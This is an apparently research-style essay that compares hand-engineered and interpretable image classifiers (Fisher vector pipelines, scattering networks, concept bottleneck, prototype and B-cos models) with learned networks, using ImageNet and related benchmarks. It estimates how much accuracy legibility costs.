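The size of the dataset probably helped the networks. Russakovsky and colleagues say that so much training data, along with efficient software and graphics processors (GPUs), made it possible to train networks directly on images. A contest with a few thousand photographs might have favoured the pipelines.

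Computation is harder to control for. AlexNet trained for about a week on two GPUs. The teams that used pipelines gave no comparable figure in their 2012 contest summaries, so the compute penalty for that year is unknown.

Pipelines did benefit from larger computations, up to a point. The Xerox and INRIA team entered one system that described each photograph with 64,000 numbers and another that used about a million. The error was 33.4% for the smaller system and 27.1% for the larger. But when Oxford added detectors for individual objects and a further set of classifiers to its 2012 pipeline, the error fell only from 27.3% to 27.0%. The Tokyo team gained less than half a point by combining its Fisher vectors with a second kind of image summary. These experiments suggest that the usual ways of enlarging a pipeline would not have closed a gap of ten points.

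The networks' progress in 2013 also did not depend on much larger computers. One of Clarifai's networks, used on its own, had an error rate of 12.5% after ten days of training on a single GPU. That is fewer GPU-days than AlexNet used, although the GPU may have been faster. Matthew Zeiler, who built the network, chose its layout with a technique that displays what a network's internal features respond to. This after-the-fact explanation helped him improve a system that people could not read directly. By 2014 the leading networks did use more hardware. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports two to three weeks of training on four GPUs for each network.

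Researchers put more effort into the pipelines before 2012 and into the networks afterwards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, count 29 contest entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and a peak of 172 in 2016. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks, as did almost all teams in 2014. Some of the people who knew most about pipelines also switched. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman belonged to the Oxford team whose Fisher vector entry had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012, and two years later their networks had an error rate of 7.3%.

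The 2012 comparison is hard to dismiss because AlexNet was a new entrant, used the same photographs, and beat several expert teams. Those teams' three best pipelines all had error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%, so the runner-up was not unusually weak. The 2013 comparisons are nearly as good. Together, the comparisons put the error ratio between 1.3 and 1.9 when skilled engineers were working on both methods.

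A developer who suddenly had to replace a network with a hand-engineered pipeline would have to start from existing pipelines, which are about as good as they were in 2013. The later ratio of 11.6 is therefore a rough guide to the immediate loss, but it would overstate the loss after several years of renewed work. The developer might not even match the published accuracy at first, since a 2019 reimplementation of Fisher vectors failed to do so.

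### Finding objects as well as naming them

Detection contests score the boxes that a detector draws around the objects it names. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. A second box around the same object counts as a mistake. The usual score, mean average precision, rewards a detector for finding many objects with few false alarms. It is averaged over the object classes, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

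Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, introduced R-CNN, the system that overtook hand-engineered detectors on PASCAL VOC. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, uses a learned network to compute features for each region, and passes the features to one linear classifier per class. Girshick and colleagues report that it scored 54% on the 2010 version of the test, compared with 33% for the deformable part model. Researchers had tuned the part model for HOG features over several years, according to *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014).

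But the part model was no longer the best hand-engineered detector. Course slides from the University of Washington (2014) also give results for Regionlets, a 2013 detector that could run on hand-designed descriptors. On the 2007 version of the test, the part model scored 33.7%, Regionlets 41.7% and R-CNN 54.2%. Comparing R-CNN with Regionlets instead of the part model reduces the gap from 20.5 points to 12.5.

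R-CNN also had more data. It was trained first on ImageNet's classification photographs and then on the much smaller PASCAL set, while the part model had only the PASCAL photographs. The second round of training added about 8 points. Without it, R-CNN still scored up to 46.2%, so features learned for a different task beat the hand-designed ones by 4.5 points. The comparison does not measure how well a network would have done without the ImageNet photographs.

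The gap also depended heavily on the object. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) lists results for each PASCAL class, with an average of 30.7% for a part model on HOG features and 54.2% for R-CNN. The part model trailed by about 46 points on dogs (10.3% against 56.1%) and 41 on birds (9.3% against 50.0%), but by only about 5 on horses (55.4% against 60.6%).

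ImageNet added its own detection contest in 2013, with 200 classes. Hand-designed descriptors were still competitive there, a year after AlexNet. The winning team, from the University of Amsterdam and the company Euvision, described each candidate box with colour versions of SIFT and scored 19.2% without a network. The team raised this to 22.6% by adjusting the box scores with the output of a network trained to estimate which objects a photograph contained. The company NEC entered Regionlets with hand-designed descriptors and scored 19.6%. OverFeat, a learned network from New York University, scored 19.4%, although it had extra training photographs.

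The tie did not last. Russakovsky and colleagues report that R-CNN reached 31.4% on the same test, using the 2013 detection photographs and the classification photographs. The contest's best result rose to 43.9% in 2014, again with extra photographs. The best detectors using only the supplied photographs reached 62.1% in 2015, 66.3% in 2016 and 73.2% in 2017.

Some of the early rise came from a larger training set, which the organisers introduced in 2014. Retraining the Amsterdam system from 2013 on the larger set raised its score from 22.6% to 26.3%, and R-CNN gained a similar amount, from 31.4% to 34.5%. At this scale, a system built mostly on hand-designed descriptors benefited from extra photographs about as much as a learned one. The Amsterdam team had moved to deep learning by 2014, and its new system scored 32.0% on the larger set, so changing the method added nearly 6 points with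 the same data. As in classification, the gap between one team's two systems was smaller than the gap between the best systems of each kind.

### How much more can ImageNet show?

The contest ended in 2017, and its last workshop, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), dealt partly with the remaining problems. By then, systems had little room to improve on the classification test. Microsoft had already described a network with a 4.94% error rate as better than people at sorting photographs into the 1,000 classes. In 2016 the top two teams differed by 0.04 percentage points, or 40 photographs out of 100,000, too few to show which system was better.

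Wrong labels limit the test further. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five with the wrong label, or 0.3%. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.8%. At 0.3%, about 330 of the 100,000 test photographs would have wrong labels, which could account for up to 15% of the 2017 winner's 2,251 errors.

These labelling mistakes matter little for the pipelines, whose errors were mostly real, but they can make up a large share of a network's errors and so lower the error ratio. Leaving out 0.3 points of error on both sides would raise the 2017 ratio from 11.6 to about 13.5. The mistakes also limit the ratio with the 2012 pipeline to around 80, because a network that got only the mislabelled photographs wrong would still have an error of about 0.3%.

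Top-1 accuracy, which allows only one guess, leaves more room for improvement, but some top-1 misses come from ambiguous photographs. One network in the 2013 contest missed the label with its first guess on 34.7% of validation photographs and with all five guesses on 14.2%. Some of the extra misses were real mistakes, but others would have been photographs of both a strawberry and an apple in which the network first named the one that wasn't the label. A more capable system cannot reliably avoid those misses, so gains at the top of either scale are weak evidence about the capability lost to legibility. The comparisons from 2012 and 2013 do not have this problem, because both kinds of system were still making thousands of genuine errors.

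## Which hand-designed parts cost the accuracy?

The pipelines that AlexNet outperformed differed from it in their hand-written descriptors, the statistical model that combined those descriptors, and their linear classifier. Researchers have since replaced these parts one at a time. Their experiments suggest that hand-written rules for the early steps reduce accuracy only slightly, and that most of the loss came from having no trained layers to combine the results of those rules. Such layers are the hardest part of a network to read.

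### Training more than the last step

The smallest change keeps the descriptors and the Fisher vector, the long list of numbers that summarises a photograph's patches, and replaces only the linear classifier. *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks* (Perronnin and Larlus, 2015) fed Fisher vectors into several layers and trained those layers together on the labels. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports that this hybrid reached 55.6% top-1 and 78.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's 2012 photographs, compared with 56.5% and 79.1% for a public version of AlexNet. The hybrid's top-5 error was therefore 1.03 times AlexNet's, while the corresponding ratio in the 2012 contest was 1.6.

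AlexNet's error in the contest was 16.4%, compared with 20.9% for the public version. Averaging several networks explains only part of the difference. AlexNet's developers also averaged the results for several altered copies of each test photograph, and the public version is a separate implementation. Comparing one network with one hybrid isolates the effect of the design better because it excludes the benefit of averaging.

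It is harder to tell how much the new classifier added. Sánchez and Perronnin's earlier linear version scored 54.3% top-1 and 74.3% top-5, so the trained layers appear to have added 1.3 and 4.1 points. They may have added more than 4.1 points to the top-5 score, because the linear version had two advantages. It averaged a SIFT system with a colour system, and SIFT alone reached only 67.9% top-5. It was also tested on the 2010 photographs, which seem to be easier, since a single AlexNet scored 81.7% top-5 on them. But the hybrid also recorded the positions of patches differently, which could account for some of the gain.

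*Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* reports a better-matched test. The Oxford team inserted one trained layer into a Fisher vector pipeline and kept the descriptors, final linear classifier and 2010 photographs the same.

| System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer of Fisher vectors | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Two layers, with their outputs joined | 59.5% | 79.2% |
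| AlexNet | 61.0% | 81.7% |

The extra layer closed about three-quarters of the top-1 gap and half of the top-5 gap. AlexNet also trained on altered copies of the photographs, which the Oxford team did not use, so part of the remaining gap may not be due to hand-engineering. The second layer alone reached 56.2% top-1, not much better than the first alone. Most of the gain came from giving the classifier both layers' outputs. Vector length does not explain that gain, because Sánchez and Perronnin's vectors were more than twice as long and scored lower.

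The inserted layer starts out fairly readable. For each small region of the photograph, it computes 1,000 scores, one for each class. One score, for example, measures how much the region looks like part of a horse. But the next step uses PCA to mix the scores of four neighbouring regions into 256 numbers, which no longer correspond to named classes.

Training can also improve the statistical model inside the Fisher vector. *Deep Fisher Kernels* describes a method that trains this model and the classifier together, and reports better accuracy than with a fixed model.

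### Filters from a formula

Stéphane Mallat's group in Paris worked in the opposite direction. They started with a scattering transform, a network whose filters all come from formulas, and then added learned parts.

The transform uses wavelets, which are short ripples of a set width and angle that fade out at both ends. It slides each wavelet over the photograph and measures how well every spot matches it. It then takes the size of each match, called the modulus, and averages the sizes over a neighbourhood. For a photograph x, a wavelet ψ with width j and angle θ, and an averaging window φ, the first-order numbers are

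S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ(j,θ)| ⋆ φ

where ⋆ stands for convolution.

The modulus is needed because the positive and negative parts of ripples cancel out when averaged. For a row of pixels with brightness 10, 20, 10, 20, 10, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 10, −10, 10, −10. These average to zero, the same as for a blank wall. The modulus removes the minus signs, so the average becomes 10, and it stays at 10 if the stripes move one pixel to the side.

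In practice, scattering transforms use each wavelet in two versions, a quarter of a wave apart. If the two versions match the photograph with strengths 3 and 4, the modulus is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Shifting the photograph slightly changes the 3 and the 4 but hardly changes the 5. The modulus therefore discards the phase, which records exactly where the crests of the ripples fall.

Averaging blurs the result, so the transform runs a second round of wavelets on the first round's sizes to recover some of the lost detail:

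S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ(j,θ)| ⋆ ψ(j′,θ′)| ⋆ φ

Two rounds are enough in practice. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) measured how much of a photograph's energy (a sum of squared values) each round captures. With wavelets of four widths, the blurred photograph and the first two rounds together contained 99.4% of the energy.

With four widths, eight angles and three colour channels, the transform produces 1,251 numbers for each position on a 14 by 14 grid. A first-order number, which might give the strength of fine vertical stripes near the top left, is about as readable as a SIFT number. A second-order number is harder to read because it describes how the strength of one kind of stripe varies across the neighbourhood.

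The fixed transform works much better on handwritten digits than on photographs. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) put a linear classifier on top of it and got 0.8% of handwritten digits wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same approach got 27.7% wrong, three times the error of a learned network called ResNet-20. The transform's designers had shifts and bends in mind, and those are mainly how one handwritten seven differs from another. Photographs of dogs also vary in pose, breed and background, which nobody has a formula for.

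### What a learned dictionary adds

On ImageNet, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues added a step called sparse coding between the scattering transform and the classifier. Sparse coding describes something as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, known as a dictionary. One position in a photograph might become 0.8 of pattern 12 plus 0.3 of pattern 907, with zero for nearly everything else. If β is the original description, D the dictionary and α the list of amounts, none of them negative, the step looks for the α that minimises

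½‖Dα − β‖² + λ × (the sum of the amounts in α)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the original, and the second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising λ gives fewer patterns and a rougher copy.

Training tuned the 2,048 patterns and λ to make the final labels accurate rather than the copies. About 4% of the patterns, or roughly 80, were active at any given position. The copies differed from the originals by about half the originals' size, yet a classifier given only the copies reached 56.9% top-1 accuracy, compared with 42.0% for one given the originals. Zarka and colleagues interpret what the copies leave out as clutter.

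The top-1 accuracies below show the effect of the dictionary with two kinds of classifier. The multilayer classifier has two hidden layers of 4,096 units each, like the end of AlexNet.

| Step before the classifier | Linear classifier | Multilayer classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattering only | 26.1% | 42.0% |
| Scattering and a learned dictionary | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| The same, without the mathematical constraint | – | 62.8% |

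The best constrained system beat AlexNet's 56.5%, although every filter that looks for stripes and edges came from a formula.

The table also shows that the gap can't be divided neatly among the parts, because their gains overlap. The multilayer classifier and the dictionary together raise accuracy from 26.1% to 59.2%. The classifier adds 15.9 points if it comes first but only 7.6 if it comes second. The dictionary adds 25.5 points if it comes first and 17.2 if it comes second, so its share of the total gain ranges from 52% to 77%, depending on the order.

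Fisher vectors also did some of this work, without labels. With a linear classifier, they scored 54.3% on the 2010 photographs, about twice the 26.1% that scattering alone scored on the 2012 ones. Their statistical model of patches and their hundreds of thousands of numbers per photograph seem to have partly replaced trained combinations. Scattering's score is therefore a poor guide to what the best hand-designed combinations can do.

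The constraint in the last row concerns how the network finds α. The network starts with every amount at zero and repeats the same steps 12 times, once per layer. Each layer compares the part of the description not yet copied with every pattern, adjusts the amounts, and sets those below a threshold to zero. The threshold falls with each layer. As long as the network uses the same dictionary to compare and to copy, the amounts approach the solution of the formula above, so a mathematician can state the purpose of all 12 layers.

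Zarka and colleagues then let training choose a separate set of patterns for the comparisons. Top-1 accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.8%, but the output no longer solved the formula, and they describe this version as not mathematically understood. The constrained version made 1.1 times as many errors as the unconstrained one. The two are unusually well matched because they used the same data, classifier and number of layers, but the unconstrained version had about 500,000 more trained weights, which may account for some of its lead.

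Even the constrained version relies partly on experiment. Zarka and colleagues proved that the 12 steps approach the right answer quickly if a certain measure of overlap between patterns stays below 0.5. The measure was about 60 in the trained network, so the proof does not cover that network. The steps still ended with an error of only about 2%.

### How much of a deep network can stay fixed?

AlexNet was no longer a demanding standard by the time of these experiments. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) used a stronger one, the 18-layer ResNet-18. They replaced its early layers with fixed wavelets and trained a 10-layer network on top. The hybrid's top-5 error was 11.4%, against 11.1% for a ResNet-18 they trained the same way, so fixing the early layers barely reduced accuracy.

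Oyallon and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. The hybrid misclassified 6.9% of the photographs, 1.6 times the 4.3% error rate of the learned network it was adapted from. They point out that other researchers had put a lot of effort into tuning the training settings for ordinary networks, and that they used those settings for the hybrid mostly unchanged. That could explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

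Hand-designed wavelet filters helped when training photographs were scarce. Trained on only 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, the hybrid was right 54.7% of the time and the ordinary network 46.5%. With 1,000 photographs, the hybrid's lead shrank to two percentage points. An ordinary network has to use some of its limited data to learn that a shifted edge is still an edge, which is already built into the wavelets.

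Zarka, Guth and Mallat went further, keeping the wavelets fixed at every level of the network and training only the mixing of channels. A channel is a map of one kind of feature across the photograph, such as the strength of vertical stripes. The fixed wavelets combine values from neighbouring positions, while the learned mixing combines different features at the same position.

| What training sets | ImageNet top-1 error | CIFAR-10 error |
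| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the final classifier, with fixed mixing | 73.0% | 27.7% |
| One learned mixing step at each level | 42.3% | 12.8% |
| A further learned step at each level, with a threshold | 29.7% | 7.6% |
| Everything (ResNet-18 for ImageNet, ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10) | 30.2% | 8.8% |

The network with fixed wavelets slightly beat the fully learned ones when it had enough learned mixing, but it made 2.4 times as many errors as ResNet-18 on ImageNet when the mixing was also fixed. The fixed mixing was a fairly crude rule that mainly averaged and dropped channels, so a better rule might have lost less accuracy. The fixed-wavelet design also needs more trained weights because it mixes more channels.

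In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, the same group (Guth, Zarka and Mallat) asked which fixed operation matters most. They found that discarding the phase was both sufficient and necessary to match ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet. Networks that kept the phase and only set small values to zero were much less accurate. So an operation that people chose for mathematical reasons was essential, at least in this family of networks.

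It does not suit every task, though. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) reports that keeping the phase improved results by 1.03 decibels in a network that produces an output for every pixel. The phase records the exact position of edges, which matters little for recognizing a horse in a photograph but a lot for predicting each pixel. Two other rules suggested by scattering theory, including one that forced the phase to vary smoothly, made the results worse. Someone who fixes an operation by hand therefore has to know in advance which information the task does not need.

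### Do the early filters need a designer?

If hand-designed filters do as well as learned ones, it might be because engineers found the right filters or because almost any filters would do. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* by fixing the filters at random values and training only the mixing of channels. On ImageNet these networks came close to fully trained ones, and on a smaller dataset the gap disappeared as the networks got wider. Networks with trained filters and random channel mixing did far worse.

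The filters could not be completely arbitrary. Accuracy fell sharply when every channel used the same nine random filters, and the network failed when the filters only copied each pixel. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that a varied set of filters covers all the frequencies in a photograph, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and that training picks out the useful ones. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) offers some theoretical support, proving that some scattering networks are bad at telling classes apart but that good ones are easy to construct. The main factor is how well the filters' frequency range fits with the nonlinear step that follows, such as the modulus.

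The comparison between filters and mixing is uneven, as Cazenavette and colleagues acknowledge, because most of a network's weights are in the mixing. In one of their layers with 256 channels in and out, the filters would have about 21,000 weights and the mixing about 590,000. Freezing the filters leaves 97% of the layer's weights trainable, while freezing the mixing leaves 3%. Some of the advantage of learned mixing may therefore come from training more weights rather than from what those weights do.

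Simple designed filters also work. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) describes an 18-layer network in which every filter is one of 16 fixed 3×3 grids of numbers. The network beat ResNet-18 by almost 10% on Caltech101 and by 7% on Flowers102. Caltech101 has only about 9,000 photographs, so the result fits with the wavelets' advantage when data is scarce.

The results with random filters confirm that a developer who wants a legible system can use early filters that a person chose and can read. But if random filters do nearly as well, reading the chosen ones reveals little about how the network recognises a horse.

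All these experiments compare fixed filters with fairly modest networks. Oyallon and colleagues list a 200-layer network with a top-5 error of 5.8%, about half that of their hybrid. It is unknown whether fixed wavelets would reduce accuracy as little in a network of that size.

### Defined by mathematics, but not readable

Mallat's group wanted networks that mathematicians could analyse, which is a different aim from legibility. A step is mathematically defined if a formula specifies what it computes, so that people can prove facts about it. For example, they can prove that slightly warping a photograph changes the scattering transform's output only slightly. A step is readable if a person can say what its numbers mean in terms of the photograph.

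The constrained dictionary is well defined but barely readable. Each of its patterns is a list of 256 numbers, each a learned mixture of up to 13,851 scattering numbers. Suppose a photograph contains pattern 907 in the amount 0.3, which pushes the classification towards "horse". A reader knows which formula produced the 0.3 but cannot tell whether the pattern responds to a mane or to a tag naming the picture's source. The most accurate version then passes these amounts to the multilayer classifier, which has at least 21 million trained weights.

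Fixing the early layers also doesn't reduce the number of trained weights left to interpret. The hybrid that matched ResNet-18 had 12.8 million, while ResNet-18 had 11.7 million. Zarka, Guth and Mallat used fixed wavelets throughout their network, and they call the properties of the learned mixing a major open problem.

Fixed early layers do make the next layer easier to study. Oyallon and colleagues built a second hybrid with three learned layers that process each 16 by 16 pixel area separately, as the later BagNets do with larger patches. Ordinary trained layers then combine the results. The hybrid's top-1 error was 43.0%, about the same as AlexNet's 43.1%.

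Every input to the first of the three layers has a known width and angle, so the researchers could check how the layer's weights change with angle. The weights change slowly, so the layer responds in nearly the same way to a pattern and a slightly rotated copy. The researchers then rewrote the weights as a sum of slow and fast changes with angle and set the smallest 80% of the terms to zero. Accuracy fell by only about two points without retraining, so the remaining 20% of the terms captured most of what the layer did.

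That layer also accounted for most of the benefit of local learning in a separate test on Caltech-101. A linear classifier scored 62.8% on the fixed scattering numbers and 13.7 points higher on the output of the first learned layer. The second and third layers, whose inputs no longer have a known width or angle, added another 6.4 points.

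## Do interpretable-by-design networks close the gap?

Interpretable-by-design networks learn their features from data, as ordinary networks do, but pass them through a structure meant for people to read. On standard image tests, the best come within a few percentage points of ordinary networks' accuracy, and some match it. Hand-engineered pipelines never came that close. But a network can score well even if its readable structure explains little of the decision. When researchers made the decision depend on what the structure displays, accuracy fell substantially.

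### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model classifies a photograph in two steps. A network called the concept predictor gives a score between 0 and 1 to each item on a list of named concepts, for instance 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "red wing". A label predictor, usually a linear classifier, then turns the scores into a label, such as a species of bird. The label predictor never receives the photograph, so in principle the scores contain everything that affects the label. If the model misses a curved beak, a user can set that score to 1 and rerun the label predictor.

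Training requires photographs with labels for both the concepts and the class. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) describe three methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels, and separately fits the label predictor to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its scores.
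- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising (error in the class) + λ × (error in the concepts).

If λ is 0, joint training produces an ordinary network, because it does nothing to make the scores match their names. Even with a larger λ, the scores can match their names less closely if that improves label accuracy enough, which is why joint training often gives the most accurate labels. Independent training keeps the scores closest to their names, but the label predictor then has to use imperfect scores, which it was not trained on.

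The concept embedding model is a more accurate variant. For each concept, the network computes one list of numbers for "present", c⁺, and another for "absent", c⁻. It mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

mixed list = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends this design and calls the concept probabilities the model's explanation. But the label predictor receives the mixed lists, which contain many more numbers than the probabilities a user reads.

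Labelling the concepts in a million photographs by hand is too expensive, so many developers now use a language model to list concepts for each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each photograph by representing both as comparable lists of numbers.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. (One of them was Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that legibility generally costs accuracy.) It works as follows:

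1. A learned network turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of features for each area.
2. The model compares every area with a set of stored prototypes. Each prototype is the feature list of a patch from a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the score of the best-matching area.
4. A linear classifier adds up the weighted scores for each class.

A user can then see that the model chose "cardinal" because one area of the image resembles the crest in a particular training photograph and another resembles the beak in a second one. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so the user has to guess what each matched pair of patches has in common. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a prototype that confuses birds' heads with their wings.

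The same work compares prototype networks on CUB, a set of bird photographs, by accuracy and by purity, which measures how consistently a prototype picks out the same part of the bird. ProtoPNet was 79.2% accurate, with a purity of 0.44 out of 1. Two later designs were more accurate but less pure. ProtoPool reached 85.5% accuracy with a purity of 0.35, and ProtoTree reached 82.2% with a purity of 0.13. But in another model, splitting ten inconsistent prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

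Prototypes seem to reduce accuracy with some underlying networks but not others. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) compared ProtoPNet with an ordinary classifier on three networks. ProtoPNet was 0.7 percentage points more accurate with ResNet-50 and 2.3 points more accurate with VGG-16, but 3.5 points less accurate with DenseNet-161, the best of the three. The highest accuracy on any network was therefore 84.0% without prototypes and 80.5% with them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes matching black-box accuracy with a truly interpretable model as an unsolved problem.

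### BagNets and B-cos networks

Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet applies the same learned network to every small patch of a photograph, averages the results and passes the average to a linear classifier. The score for "horse" therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each patch, so the contribution of a tag in the corner should be easy to spot. A Fisher vector classifier's score would split the same way without the square roots.

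BagNets matched AlexNet's 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels. They reached 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, which is slightly below the 88.9% of the ResNet-18 that Oyallon and colleagues trained. BagNets were also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570.

The patch contributions show where the evidence is, but not what the network recognises there, because a deep network still processes each patch. The design also ignores how the patches are arranged, so it cannot detect whether a horse's head is attached to a horse's body.

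B-cos networks can use the whole photograph. An ordinary unit's weighted sum is large if the input is large or if it points in the same direction as the weights. The cosine of the angle between them measures this alignment, and is 1 when they match perfectly. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the weighted sum with

output = (size of the input) × cosine × |cosine|^(B − 1)

where the weights have a standard size. If B is 2 and the input has size 1, a perfect match gives 1, but a cosine of 0.5 gives only 0.25. Units therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble their weights, which pushes training towards weights that look like meaningful patterns.

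For any photograph x, the network's layers combine into a single matrix of weights, W(x), and the scores equal W(x) multiplied by x, so each pixel's contribution to a score can be calculated exactly. But W(x) changes with every photograph, so the weights that explain one decision can't be used to predict the next.

In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues converted ordinary networks to this design and trained them further. To test the explanations, they placed nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the evidence for a class fell on the photograph of that class. The share rose from 21% to 88% for ResNet-18.

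Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate on ImageNet than the originals, but they had also had more training. The apparent loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. A converted version of an older ResNet-50 scored 76.5% top-1, against 76.1% for the original. But the converted version of a better-trained ResNet-50 scored 77.3%, 3.6 points below the original's 80.9%. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes B-cos networks as competitive in vision and language, which is fair if a 3.6-point gap counts as competitive.

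### How large are the reported gaps?

The most useful comparisons keep the underlying features the same. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the CBM-Suite methods, takes features from a trained ResNet-50 and compares a concept bottleneck model built on them with a linear classifier that uses them directly.

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the concept model scored 82.3% and the unrestricted classifier 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues then trained the concept model to imitate the unrestricted classifier's scores for every class as well as to give the right label. This raised the concept model to 85.5%. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the concept model scored 33.6% without this training and 35.4% with it, compared with 47.3% for the unrestricted classifier.

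Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested concept models on the full ImageNet in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, allowing each class to depend on about 30 concepts. Thirty concepts are still a lot to read, but far fewer than the 262,144 numbers in a Fisher vector. The table compares the paper's results with the others.

| Readable model | Test | Its accuracy | Unrestricted accuracy | Difference | Error ratio |
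| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts with a teacher, ResNet-50 (Tapli and colleagues) | ImageNet100 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 points | 1.7 |
| Concepts with a teacher, ResNet-50 (Tapli and colleagues) | Places365 | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 points | 1.2 |
| Concepts, ResNet-50 (Du and colleagues) | ImageNet | 66.3% | 73.1% | 6.8 points | 1.3 |
| Concepts, ViT-L/14 (Du and colleagues) | ImageNet | 80.6% | 84.1% | 3.5 points | 1.2 |
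| B-cos, better-trained ResNet-50 (Arya and colleagues) | ImageNet | 77.3% | 80.9% | 3.6 points | 1.2 |

The accuracy gap between the concept model and the unrestricted classifier is twice as large on Places365 as on ImageNet100, but the ratio of their error rates is smaller. Both models misclassify more than half of the Places365 photographs, so neither error rate can be double the other.

Better components can almost remove the gap. Tapli and colleagues' concept model, using the newer network Perception Encoder and concept scores from the vision-language model SigLIP, reached 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% without the concepts. With the same network but scores from another vision-language model, SAIL, it reached only 93.6%. The list of concepts is not necessarily easier to read with SigLIP than with SAIL, so a small gap may depend on how much information the scores carry rather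 than on how well people understand them.

Small gaps can also mislead for simpler reasons. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports 98.2% accuracy for a prototype network and 99.1% for ResNet-50 on a subset of ImageNet's validation photographs. The gap is only 0.9 points, but the prototype network made about twice as many errors. In *DINO-QPM* (2026), an interpretable model beat a linear classifier when both used features from DINOv2 networks. But the linear classifier was less accurate than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, so some of the interpretable model's lead may come from a weak baseline.

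### When the names of the concepts do not matter

Tapli and colleagues found a more serious problem in many recent concept models, including the influential Label-Free CBM. These models compute the concept scores with one linear layer and the label with another. Let v be the list of features from a photograph, W₁ the weights of the concept layer and W₂ the weights of the label predictor. Then

concept scores = W₁v

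class scores = W₂(W₁v) = (W₂W₁)v = Wv

The concept layer and the label predictor are together equivalent to a single layer with weights W, which is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. If the concept layer preserves enough of the features, the label predictor can undo its transformation.

Suppose a photograph has two features, a and b, and the best score for "horse" is 3a + b. One model has the concepts "mane" = a + b and "hooves" = a − b, and its label predictor can compute 2 × mane + hooves = 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. Another model has the concepts "contract" = 2a and "verdict" = a + b, and its label predictor can add them to get 3a + b as well. Both models make the same decisions, but only the first model's concepts sound like a reasonable explanation.

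Linear concept models kept over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 when Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or with terms from Roman law. A user would still have received a list of concepts and weights for each decision, but the concept names would have been meaningless as explanations.

Tapli and colleagues address this by putting a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor, so that the layers no longer collapse into one. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, but it was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. A vision-language model assigns a list of numbers to any string, even a meaningless one. A photograph's similarities to thousands of such strings describe it in detail, much as distances to enough arbitrary landmarks locate a house.

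The nonlinear step therefore makes the concepts matter more, but it does not guarantee that the model uses them as a person would. Tapli and colleagues warn that the models trained with a teacher also need checking, because they may carry information about the label that the concepts do not express. If so, the 85.5% on ImageNet100 could overstate what a fully legible concept model would achieve.

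Limiting each class to a few concepts should make it harder for the label predictor to undo the concept layer. Du and colleagues used such a limit in a model that computes each concept's weights from its wording. They then replaced the whole list of concepts with one that a different language model wrote for the same classes. Without further training, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.6% to 51.7%. Some of the new concepts were nearly the same as the old ones, such as "a quad/lawn" instead of "a central quad or lawn" for "campus", which would make no difference to a person. The wording clearly affected the model's predictions, but the model seems to have relied on more than what the words meant.

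### What do the scores for birds contain?

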